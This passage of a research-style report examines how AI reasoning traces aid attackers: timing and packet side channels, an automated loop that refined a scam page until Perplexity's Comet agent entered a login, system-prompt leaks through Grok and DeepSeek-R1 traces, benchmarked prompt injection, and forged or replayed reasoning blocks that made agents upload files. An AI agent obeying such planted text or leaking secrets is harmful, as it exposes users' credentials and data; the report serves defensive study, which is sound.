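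Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used this relationship to infer what a model had been asked to do. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same sentence. They identified the target language with an average precision of 76% to 83%, depending on the model, by timing 50 translations over a network. They also timed GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers as it sorted texts into two classes and explained its choices. They inferred the class correctly 74.7% of the time, though they had included sample answers that exaggerated the difference in length between the two classes.

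Response time is a less reliable indicator of token count on commercial services than on a researcher's own machine. The correlation between the two was at least 0.987 for the models that Zhang and colleagues ran locally, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o, mainly because the load on OpenAI's servers varied. A large difference in reasoning length, like the one Green created, would be easier to detect despite this variation than a few extra words of explanation.

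Techniques that providers use to speed up their models can also leak information, because they save more time on predictable text. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) identified the topic of a conversation with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish specific messages or infer the user's language.

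Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) is the largest test of commercial models. It examines whether an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, could recognise a conversation's topic from the size and timing of its encrypted packets. McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 wordings 100 times each, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering questions and tested them on wordings not used in training. On a scale where 100% means perfect separation, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models. Packet size usually revealed more than timing. For GPT-4o mini, classifiers scored 98.6% using size alone and 76.7% using timing alone.

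McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, the classifier could catch a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. This projection is fragile. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of correct alerts fell from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would explain that drop, because it scales up to about four per 10,000 conversations. The 100% figures may therefore only mean that the test was too small to contain a false alarm. Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), acknowledges that the volume and diversity of the data limit these estimates.

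The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

Agents call a model many times, which gives an eavesdropper a longer pattern to analyse. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded the encrypted traffic of agent teams doing ten kinds of task, such as fixing software bugs and analysing contracts. Their classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Without size information, it still identified 54% to 59% from the rhythm of the traffic. But all the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the classifier only had to choose among ten known tasks. When the researchers trained it on teams with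 one structure and tested it on teams with another, accuracy fell to 52%.

### What it would cost to hide the length

Stricter checks on encrypted blocks can stop replay, but they don't hide the length or timing of the reasoning. Encrypting a text barely changes its length, and a model that returns no block still takes time to reason. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes side channels as by-products of efficient design rather than defects in encryption.

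The classic defence against timing attacks in cryptography is constant-time code, which takes the same time whatever the secret is. *DALC-CT* rates it among the most effective defences, but extremely difficult to write. To do the same, a reasoning model would have to take as long on every easy question as on the hardest one. Zhang and colleagues estimated that delaying every translation to match the slowest language would add about 13% to the average response time of two models and 93% to that of a third. Reasoning traces vary far more in length than translations. If a response with a 500-token trace were delayed to match one with a 20,000-token trace, the user would wait about 40 times as long.

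A less wasteful option is to round each length up, for example to the next power of two. There are seven such sizes from 512 to 32,768 tokens, so the length of one response could reveal at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits. Rounding would at most double the length of any trace above the minimum. It would hide small accidental differences, but Green's attack deliberately creates a large difference and needs only one bit from each response.

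Random delays also have a weakness, because an attacker can average them out by repeating a request. If the delays have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n measurements has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so repeating a request 100 times reduces the noise to a tenth.

Telling the model to write a fixed amount is an unreliable defense. When Zhang and colleagues asked for 60-word explanations, the attack's success fell from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o but rose slightly for Gemma 2, from 79.3% to 80.3%. This would probably work even less well on a reasoning trace, since Kwon and colleagues found that models follow instructions about form far less often in their reasoning than in their answers.

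Providers have mostly protected the packets of the streamed answer. McDonald and Bar Or measured three remedies on GPT-4o mini, which benefited less from them than most models:

| Remedy | Classifier's score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
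| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI and Microsoft chose to add random text to responses. This lowered the attack's score by less than five points, but Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. That judgment is plausible for rare topics, where even a few false alarms outnumber the correct alerts. In the main test, the attack scored 90.1% against GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, yet only about 1% of the projected alerts were correct. None of the three remedies hides the pause before the answer begins, which is when a model does most of its hidden reasoning.

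Providers could also report less precise token counts, but customers pay for reasoning tokens, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both report them as part of the billed output. If providers reported only a daily total, developers couldn't tell which requests were expensive or check the charge for a single request.

Removing only the reasoning count may achieve little if the total remains. Qu and colleagues tested this against a different attack, which uses the count to guide its extraction of hidden traces. Removing the count reduced the attack's average success on three open-weight models from 46.0% to 14.7%, but success rose back to 30.3% when the attacker used the total instead. With no usage figures, success stayed between 12.0% and 15.0%.

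### Refusing before the reasoning starts

Green suggests that models may need a "policy gate", a check that rejects a dangerous request before the model reasons about it. But Green also points out that deciding whether a request is dangerous often requires reasoning. If the model considers the secret while deciding, the time it takes to refuse can leak the secret too.

Many refusals may not need much reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared four open-weight models' decisions with and without written reasoning, and 70% to 97% of the decisions stayed the same. Reasoning also did not make any model consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. A quick check could therefore handle many clear cases. Green's request would be harder to catch because the requested calculation is harmless and the answer contains nothing forbidden.

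A separate model could make the decision without receiving the secret. Its response time would then depend only on the request, which the attacker already knows. But it couldn't reject every request whose difficulty depends on private data, because this is also true of ordinary tasks. The booking agent has to reason for longer when its user has coeliac disease, since it must check each restaurant's menu.

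### How realistic the threat is

Green's attack requires a secret that the model can read and the attacker can't, a model that will do the uneven task, and enough requests to overcome the noise. The booking app is a poor target because the profile belongs to the user who is asking. An assistant with other patients' records in its instructions is a better one. The attacker there may need only one bit, such as whether a neighbour has a particular diagnosis, so the method's slowness offers little protection.

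Secrets can also leak through length without a specially designed request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that checks text against confidential rules and explains any violations. The length of the explanation could reveal how many rules the text broke, which could help a user work out the rules.

An eavesdropper on the restaurant's Wi-Fi is less of a threat to the booking app's user. A long pause might mean that the agent was considering the user's antidepressant, or equally that it had many restaurants to compare. To tell which, the eavesdropper would need to know how long the same request takes without the prescription. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists what traffic analysis requires in practice: a position on the network path, classifiers trained for each agent and provider, and a willingness to accept answers that are only probable. An internet provider or a government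 can meet these requirements more easily than a stranger in a restaurant.

Repeated requests may also expose an attacker. *Mirage* (2026), which studies a timing leak from the memory that models share between requests, notes that each probe reveals at most a few bits. The attacker therefore has to keep probing, and a provider can look for that pattern without knowing which data is secret.

Anthropic's view that the side channel has no security implications is defensible for its own service, because Green's test broke no encryption and exposed no other customer's data. The developer had chosen to give the model a secret and then let a stranger question it. But patients whose records are in an assistant's instructions can't check whether its developer knows about the leak. Anthropic had also said that replay had no security implications, and by August other researchers had turned it into a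 working attack.

Developers can prevent this leak by keeping secrets out of the model's input when the user isn't entitled to see them. The hospital's software could check who is logged in and send the model only that patient's record, so the assistant's response time would reveal nothing about other patients' records.

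## How visible reasoning helps attackers improve an attack

When an agent explains why it won't use a web page, the page's owner learns what to change. A scammer can correct the faults the agent named, have it look at the page again, and repeat this until it stops objecting. The scammer only needs to see how the agent tells a safe page from a dangerous one, so this works even if the trace contains no private data.

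The scammer doesn't need access to a victim's computer either. Anyone can install a browser with a built-in agent, test pages on their own copy, and read whatever reasoning the company shows its customers.

### The Comet experiment

*AgenticBlabbering*, a report by the security company Guardio, tested this idea on Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity (covered by The Hacker News, March 2026). Comet's agent can log in to sites, click through pages and fill in forms for the user. A model on Perplexity's servers selects the actions, and a browser extension carries them out. The researchers used their own computer to record the messages between the model and the extension. Encryption protects these messages from strangers on the network, but not from the owner of the computer running the browser.

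The messages contained the agent's reasoning about each page, including what it considered suspicious or safe and what it planned to do next. They also contained its tool calls and frequent screenshots, which could show an open inbox or invoice. The researchers noticed that the screenshots were in public cloud storage, where anyone with the full link could open them without logging in.

Comet's users already see some of this. The *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, records that the browser displays a chain of thought and a list of the agent's actions. Guardio describes the traffic as much richer than what the user sees, but doesn't say which objections appeared only in the traffic.

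The researchers then automated the revision of a scam page. A second AI agent received the recorded traffic and the current page's code, rewrote the page to address the objections, and published the new version for Comet to visit. Comet's task was always to log in to the user's account at a pet shop and submit a refund form. Guardio compares this loop to a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces images and another criticises them until they look real. Both models normally learn in such a network, but here only the page changed.

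The first page was deliberately crude, and Comet warned that it looked like phishing. The second version looked more professional, and Comet gave a calmer, more specific warning that the business might not be real. In the third round, Comet read the page's text as well as looking at a screenshot and, according to Guardio, flagged the kind of frightening message that works well on people. In the fourth round, Comet raised no meaningful concerns, entered the login details and said it had submitted a refund form that did not exist. The whole run took less than four minutes.

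Neither Guardio nor The Hacker News includes a response from Perplexity, and the company doesn't appear to have answered publicly elsewhere. It has responded to other research on Comet, though. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity hired the security firm to test the browser before launch and later publicly described how it had addressed the findings. The Hacker News also reports that Perplexity fixed separate flaws, found by Zenity Labs, that had let attackers use a meeting invitation to steal local files or take over a password manager.

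### How much the reasoning contributed

The experiment shows that an automated loop can get a scam past Comet, but not how much the reasoning helped. Guardio reports one run of one scam against one product. The four rounds allowed only three revisions, and the researchers had made the first page as bad as they could. A capable language model might have fixed the same faults if asked three times for a more convincing page. Guardio had found in earlier research that a single request could produce a convincing fake shop.

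The experiment does not show how many rounds the reasoning trace saved the attacker, because the researchers did not repeat the loop with less feedback. They could have given one version only the result of each visit and another only the warning on the user's screen.

The rest of the traffic may have helped too. In the third round, Comet went on to read the page's text, and the researchers concluded from this that the page had passed the visual check. They could have seen Comet reading the text from the tool calls alone. Perplexity could keep the reasoning on its servers, but it has to send the tool calls to the browser, because the browser carries them out.

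Guardio also argues that a page that works against Comet once will work against every Comet user. This is plausible, since the users share the same model, but the researchers tested the page only with their own request. They don't report how often the final version worked on repeat visits, or whether it worked with differently worded requests. Perplexity can also change the model at any time, and a scammer would then have to start testing again.

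OpenAI's testing of its own browser agent provides better evidence that attackers value the trace. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find the agent's weaknesses. The attacker can try an attack in a simulator before settling on it, and the simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI says this feedback is richer than learning only whether an attempt succeeded. It doesn't show these traces to outsiders, and it calls its own access to them an "asymmetric advantage" over real attackers. One attack found by the system made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks. But it doesn't report how many attacks the system would have found without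 the traces, and it also has commercial reasons to keep the traces hidden.

*AutoRAN* (2025) measured how much visible reasoning helps with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own safety rules. Hiding the target's reasoning reduced an automated attack's success rate on one test from 100% to 96% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 92% to 86% for Claude 3.7, and slightly increased the number of attempts it needed. The attack usually succeeded within two attempts even without the reasoning, so seeing the reasoning could not improve it much. Visible reasoning might help more against a model that is harder to fool. No published study appears to make the same comparison for prompt injection or scams aimed at agents.

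### Hidden instructions in the trace

A trace can also reveal a developer's instructions to the agent. Suppose the booking agent's trace mentions a rule to ask the user before paying any deposit above £50. A dishonest restaurant owner who tests the app would then know to charge £45, which the agent could pay without asking.

The best-known case embarrassed a company but did not help a scammer. In February 2025, people asked Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network Musk also owns. MacRumors (2025) reported that users who had turned on the "Think" setting could see in Grok's reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

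Models sometimes invent instructions when asked for them, but Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that this one was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, describes an archived conversation in which the user had also asked Grok to share its instructions, so at least one disclosure answered a direct request. Jones found that by early March, Grok was naming Musk in answer to the original question.

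Babuschkin presented the episode as proof that xAI's openness worked, since users could inspect Grok's instructions. But according to The Decoder (2025), the instructions included a rule never to display them, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep Grok from including them in answers by accident.

In 2025, the security company Trend Micro found that DeepSeek-R1 leaked an API key in its reasoning trace. The researchers had put the key in the system prompt and told the model not to disclose it. A user then asked about the service the key belonged to, without asking for the key. The final answer left the key out, but the trace included it because the model had worked out a complete example request while preparing its answer.

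The researchers also used the trace to learn about the model's limits. When DeepSeek-R1 refused a request to impersonate someone, they asked it about its rules on impersonation. They found exceptions in the trace and used them to design a request that got around the refusal.

Trend Micro's tests don't establish the claim in its summary that exposed reasoning can "significantly increase attack success rates". An automated scanner succeeded more often at stealing data and producing unsafe output than at other goals, such as getting the model to write toxic text. The researchers suspected that the visible trace caused the difference but said that confirming this would take more research. They didn't run the scanner with the trace removed. If the scanner searched the trace as well as the answer, it may also have counted secrets that appeared only in the trace, which would show that the trace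 leaks data but not that it helps an attacker plan.

Since then, hiding the trace has become common enough that *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) treats it as normal for commercial systems. Developers who use DeepSeek's models still receive the trace, so they have to remove it before showing users a response, as Trend Micro advises. They also need to keep passwords and keys out of the standing instructions.

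xAI has since begun to publish Grok's instructions. It announced this in May 2025, after another unauthorised change had made Grok give a specific response on a political topic, as VentureBeat reported. Publication gives attackers the rules without any effort, but it also lets the public check them. It is a weaker check than the trace in one respect, because readers see the version that the company uploads. The trace in February 2025 reflected what Grok had actually received.

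### Attacks that work without the trace

An attacker who can't read the trace can still observe what the agent does. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an automated prompt injection attack that improves through repeated attempts. The attacker controls one source that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and sees the agent's outward behaviour, including its tool calls and the wording of any refusal. It doesn't know the user's request or the developer's instructions, and has no access to the model's internal calculations.

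On AgentDojo's simulated tasks, the refined attacks succeeded in 17.5% to 47.8% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11.6% to 32.9% for the fixed attacks supplied with the test. The difference was much larger on another test, InjectAgent, where the success rate rose from under 4% for every model to between 33% and 90%.

When Chen and colleagues tried to make one model take harmful actions on InjectAgent, attacks based on a collection of known disguises succeeded in 24.2% of cases without refinement and 66.7% with it. Some of this improvement probably came from repetition rather than feedback, because the refined attacks had an average of 2.45 rounds per target instead of one.

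The researchers also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and fully achieved five of their nine goals, while an unrefined attack fully achieved one. But they had connected Claude Code to MiniMax-M2.1, a model from another company, and set it to approve every permission request automatically. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the attack would work against Claude models, or against users who read the requests.

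Restricting which tools the agent can use, one of AgentDojo's optional defences, worked much better than making the attacker guess. It reduced the success rate of both fixed and refined attacks on DeepSeek's model to 0.4%. An attacker gains little from knowing why an agent is suspicious if the agent can't carry out the harmful action.

An attacker may not need any feedback from the target. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks with a system that practised on other tasks, where it could examine the agents' behaviour in detail. The system then made only one attempt at each target and received no feedback. It had the user's request, the agent's public role and the description of the tool it was trying to make the agent use. Attackers often don't know the user's request. For example, a restaurant owner who plants text in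 a listing doesn't know what the next customer will ask for.

The researchers compared this system, called SAVOR, with IterInject, which they allowed five attempts per target. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over two simple defences:

| Target model | Agent Security Bench: SAVOR, one attempt | Agent Security Bench: IterInject, up to five | OpenClaw-IPI: SAVOR, one attempt | OpenClaw-IPI: IterInject, up to five |
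|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.3% | 58.5% | 82.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 57.8% | 39.5% | 60.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 41.7% |

The attack success rates on Agent Security Bench are probably higher than they would be in real use, because the test repeats the planted text in almost every tool result and makes the attacker's tool part of every stage of the work. OpenClaw-IPI, which Hou and colleagues built themselves, is stricter because the planted text appears once, the agent is warned about such text, and an attack counts only if the agent's software carried out the action. But OpenClaw-IPI has only 60 test cases for each defence, so a rate near 50% could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The researchers ran each condition once.

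SAVOR's results are consistent with reasoning traces being useful to attackers, because its preparation could draw on records of what the practice agents had been thinking when an attack failed. The results suggest that hiding the trace in a finished product may come too late, because an attacker can first practise on an open-weight model, whose trace nobody can hide, and then use the lessons elsewhere. The table doesn't show how well those lessons transfer from an open model to a different commercial one.

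### Whether an agent should explain why it stopped

Guardio recommends that an agent stop without explaining exactly why. This would make attacks like the one on Comet harder to refine, since a scammer who learns only that a page failed has to guess which part to change. But the scammer would still learn whether each version passed, and an automated system can make many guesses with little effort. To withhold the explanation, Perplexity would have to remove it from the messages it sends to the browser, not just hide it from the sidebar.

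Silence can also harm the user. In the pet shop scam, the user wants a refund and has asked the agent to log in. If the agent recognises the scam but stops without giving a reason, the user may assume that it has broken down, open the page and type in the password. A warning that the page looks like phishing prevents this, even if it also helps the scammer write a better page.

Users need to know what the agent did as well as why it stopped. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent obeys a planted instruction and then returns to the user's task. Its final answer mentions only the task, so a user who reads only that answer won't learn of the attack. Comet users may notice an attack in the agent's visible reasoning and list of actions, and the AI Agent Index found it unclear whether they have any other way to monitor the agent. OpenAI, which hides the raw trace,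 asks users of its browser to check each confirmation request before the agent sends an email or makes a purchase. They can do this only if the request states what the agent will send and to whom.

An agent can give users most of what they need without listing everything it found suspicious. When it refuses to log in to the pet shop, it could say that the page may be a phishing site, that it has not entered the password, and that the user should contact the shop through an address they already know. None of this reveals which feature of the page made the agent suspicious. If the agent chooses from four standard warnings, an attacker learns at most 2 bits (log₂ 4) per attempt, whereas a paragraph of reasoning can reveal several faults at once. The provider could keep the detailed explanation on its servers for its own security staff.

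Standard warnings work less well when the agent is wrong. A user who has bought from the shop for years can't judge a warning that gives no evidence, and the shop's owner can't correct a harmless feature that keeps triggering it. Both would benefit from the full explanation, but the provider can't easily give it to them without also giving it to scammers, who can also open an account or put up a shop page.

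## Instructions planted in an agent's reasoning

An agent builds on its own earlier conclusions. Once the booking agent works out that the user needs a gluten-free kitchen, it relies on that conclusion at every later step and has no reason to recheck the profile. An attacker who could add a false conclusion to the trace, such as that the user has already approved a deposit, might have more influence than one who put the same claim in a restaurant listing.

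### How models tell whose text they are reading

A language model reads its own earlier reasoning in the same stream of text as the user's messages and web pages. Software tags each passage with its role, such as user, tool or reasoning. Providers train models to obey the user, to use information from tool results without following commands in them, and to continue from their own reasoning.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on the tags. Agents were asked to summarise a web page while working on a computer that held a file of secrets. The page contained a hidden command to upload the file. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attacks on every model except OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning that justified the upload, the success rate rose to between 56%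 and 70%, although the tags still marked all of the text as a tool result.

The plausibility of the forged argument hardly mattered. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, forgeries with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. A model that treated the text as someone else's argument should have rejected the absurd version more often. Style had a much larger effect, as success fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's typical reasoning style.

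To examine the models' internal processing, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers called role probes. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it calculates for each token. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. For a token t with activations hₜ, the probe estimates

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

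which is the probability that the model represents the token as its own reasoning. In a conversation about gardening, the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b scored 85% with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. It still scored 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text. In the harmful requests, the forged reasoning scored 79%, which was higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%. Rewording reduced the forgeries' score to 29%.

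The success rate of forgeries also rose with their scores, from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. This partly repeats the result on style, because the groups mixed original and reworded forgeries. A test of ordinary planted commands provides more independent evidence. The researchers presented one upload command in 212 framings and measured how strongly the model represented it as the user's text. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. The relationship held even among only the framings that claimed to come from the user.

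The probes covered only four open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles better. OpenAI's GPT-5 models resisted forged reasoning better than its older ones in the chat test, but the attack still succeeded 17% to 52% of the time. Ye and colleagues placed their forgeries only in user messages and tool results, so their experiments don't measure how much more influence a forgery has in the model's actual reasoning slot. Text there has the right tag as well as the right style, which leaves the model fewer cues to tell it from its own reasoning.

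### Two demonstrations with encrypted blocks

Until providers fixed the flaw in August 2026, outsiders could insert content into a model's reasoning slot by replaying encrypted reasoning blocks. Panfilov and colleagues showed that such a block could contain a planted instruction that a different model would follow.

In a demonstration on OpenAI's service, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a block from o4-mini, then asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script it wrote added the slide and uploaded the presentation to an outside server. The file would leave the computer only if the user ran the script, and a user who read the code first could find the upload.

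The demonstration on Anthropic's models was closer to an attack on a working agent. Researchers sometimes publish long agent runs so that others can continue them without paying to repeat the earlier work. Panfilov and colleagues took a run from PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can do the later stages of training a language model. Near the end of the run, they inserted a block from Claude Haiku 4.5 containing an instruction to record the agent's research methods in a text file and upload the file after each update. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the run in Claude Code, it uploaded the file after every change.

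Such an attack required only that the victim resume the shared run with its reasoning blocks in place. Neither a person reading the log nor a filter searching it for hostile instructions would have caught the planted block, because it looked like any other string of unreadable characters. The uploads would have appeared among the agent's tool calls, so software that watches for unexpected transfers could still have caught the attack, but nothing readable would have explained why the agent made them.

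Panfilov and colleagues present both cases as proofs of concept and give no success rates. They also don't report trying the same instructions in plain text, so the demonstrations don't show how much extra authority the reasoning slot provided. Keeping a log of research methods is a natural part of a research task, so Opus 4.7 might have accepted the same request from an ordinary note. The stolen file contained a description of the work, not passwords or personal data.

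The August repairs stopped both attacks, which moved a block from one model to another. According to Becker, OpenAI still accepted replay into the same model until October, so a planted block from the victim's own model may have remained usable after August.

### Whether reasoning makes agents easier to inject

Attackers can imitate an agent's written reasoning, but reasoning in writing can also help the model detect that a command came from a web page and not from the user. Research comparing models with and without reasoning has found that reasoning can either increase or decrease vulnerability to planted instructions.

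An early comparison, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, covered three families of open-weight models: DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. The researchers paired an ordinary model with a reasoning model in each family and ran 35 probes, or automated attack tests, of seven types. Attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the ordinary ones. The small difference in the average hides large differences between types of attack:

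| Type of attack | Number of probes | Success against ordinary models | Success against reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a working jailbreak | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Misleading text added to the end of a request | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play as a model without rules | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Control codes that interfere with a terminal | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
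| Requests for malicious software | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Requests for harmful web-page code | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The reasoning models' two largest disadvantages each depend on a single probe, and even on those probes the results differed between model families. The automated search succeeded in 81.5% of attempts against DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% against the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, but in the Llama family the reasoning model was safer. On prompt injection, reasoning models did 14 percentage points better in the Qwen and Llama families and about the same in the DeepSeek family.

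These results can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the paired models differed in other ways. For example, the ordinary Qwen model specialised in programming, and the Llama reasoning model was a smaller version that Nvidia had trained further. The six injection probes also tried to override a chatbot's instructions directly, whereas planted text usually reaches an agent through its tools' results.

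Turning reasoning on and off in the same model gives a better comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic published such figures in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety and capability report that accompanied their release. The security company Gray Swan supplied Shade, an automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios. It made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. Gray Swan also trained a stronger attacker for the coding scenarios. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards:

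| Test | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, original attacker | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

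Reasoning reduced the success rate in four of the six comparisons and increased it in two. One increase was tiny, from about 12 to 24 successes in 8,000 attempts. The other was for Opus 5, whose coding results are hard to interpret because Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard passed many of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests. Sonnet 5 answered all of its requests in that test, so its coding results are easier to compare.

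The computer-use results depend on very few scenarios. With reasoning off, about 100 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in four scenarios. With reasoning on, five attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. A different choice of scenarios could have produced a much larger or smaller difference between the two settings.

Reasoning gives little protection against a persistent attacker, even where its benefit is clearest. It halved the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with all 40 without reasoning. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive because few real attackers could practise on their target's exact task or try so often.

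Other safeguards can protect a model more than reasoning does. Anthropic also tested a check that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. With reasoning on, this check cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. For Sonnet 5, it cut the rate from 19.47% to 15.76%, a smaller reduction than reasoning produced.

Older comparisons of agents with and without reasoning can be misleading. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had run with reasoning on because a default setting had changed. Citing February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat contrasted an attack that failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt on a graphical interface with reasoning on. Because the environments also differed, this comparison doesn't show that reasoning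 made the agent more vulnerable.

Users can't turn off reasoning in some newer models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or improved on Opus 5 in every prompt injection test in the card. Users can therefore get better protection from a newer model without giving up reasoning.

### Rejecting reasoning from outside the session

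If the provider bound each reasoning block to its user and conversation, a planted block would not reach the model, however persuasive its hidden instruction. But the provider would also have to reject reasoning blocks from a helpful colleague, because it can't distinguish them from an attacker's.

Plain traces like DeepSeek's don't allow the same check because they carry no code that would reveal changes. Someone who resumes a shared DeepSeek run can at least read the trace first, although the trace of a long run may be hundreds of pages.

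Rejecting outside blocks also does not protect against web pages that imitate reasoning. A provider could train its models to discount such text, but Ye and colleagues argue that a model that recognises reasoning by its style would then discount its own reasoning too. It would do extra work checking its own conclusions, and its trace would become a less reliable guide to what it does next. They suggest that a provider could instead compare each passage's tag with the role that a probe detects inside the model, and raise an alarm if the two differ. This might catch forged reasoning in a web page, but it would probably miss a planted encrypted block, because the block contains real model reasoning and sits in the reasoning slot, so the tag and the detected role match.

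### Treating shared runs as untrusted

People who resume a stranger's run can protect themselves by treating it as untrusted, like any other file from the internet. If the run still includes its reasoning blocks, they can delete those blocks and give a new agent only the readable history. But the new agent would have to work out again why the first one made each decision, and the readable history could also contain planted commands.

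Limiting what the agent can do protects the user even if the agent obeys a planted instruction. A resumed run could work on a separate machine without passwords or private files, and contact only the websites that the task requires. In the demonstration with Opus 4.7, blocking unknown servers would have stopped the upload. Information-flow control is stricter. If the software labels the whole shared run as untrusted, the agent can't take consequential actions based on it without an exception. In a long research run, though, nearly every later step depends on the earlier ones, so the user might have to approve most of the work.

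### Discarding reasoning after each turn

A more drastic option, which some Qwen models support, is to delete the reasoning after each turn. The provider would then not need to accept reasoning blocks from a client, whether planted or genuine.

The protection from deleting reasoning after each turn depends on what counts as a turn. If a turn lasts until the final answer, an agent may make dozens of tool calls within it and needs its reasoning throughout, so a planted instruction could cause harm before the provider deletes anything. If the provider deletes the reasoning after every tool call, the instruction has less time to influence the agent, but the agent has to reconstruct its plan at each step from the visible messages and tool results.

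Deleting the reasoning also does not undo its effects. Suppose a planted instruction has already made an agent create a log file and upload it twice. The next turn would start without the instruction, but the history would still show two uploads, and the agent might continue the pattern.

Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep their reasoning across turns, which gives attackers more opportunities to plant reasoning blocks. Panfilov and colleagues could insert a block into an earlier turn only if the model kept past reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models do. An agent that discards its reasoning could still keep its main conclusions by writing them in its visible messages. These would take up less space than the full trace, and the user could check them before the agent relied on them again.

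## Reading the trace to catch injection and data theft

A trace monitor is a program or model that reads an agent's reasoning to spot an attack, either during the run or afterwards. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may write down its new goal before acting on it, and a defender who reads the trace at that point can stop the agent.

### What tool calls leave out

Suppose the booking agent is about to pay a restaurant a £40 deposit. The tool call contains the recipient and the amount, which are the same whether the user agreed to deposits or a passage hidden in the listing demanded one. The trace may contain the reason for the payment. If the agent wrote that the listing requires a payment to verify the account, a monitor can compare this with the user's request for a table and block the payment.

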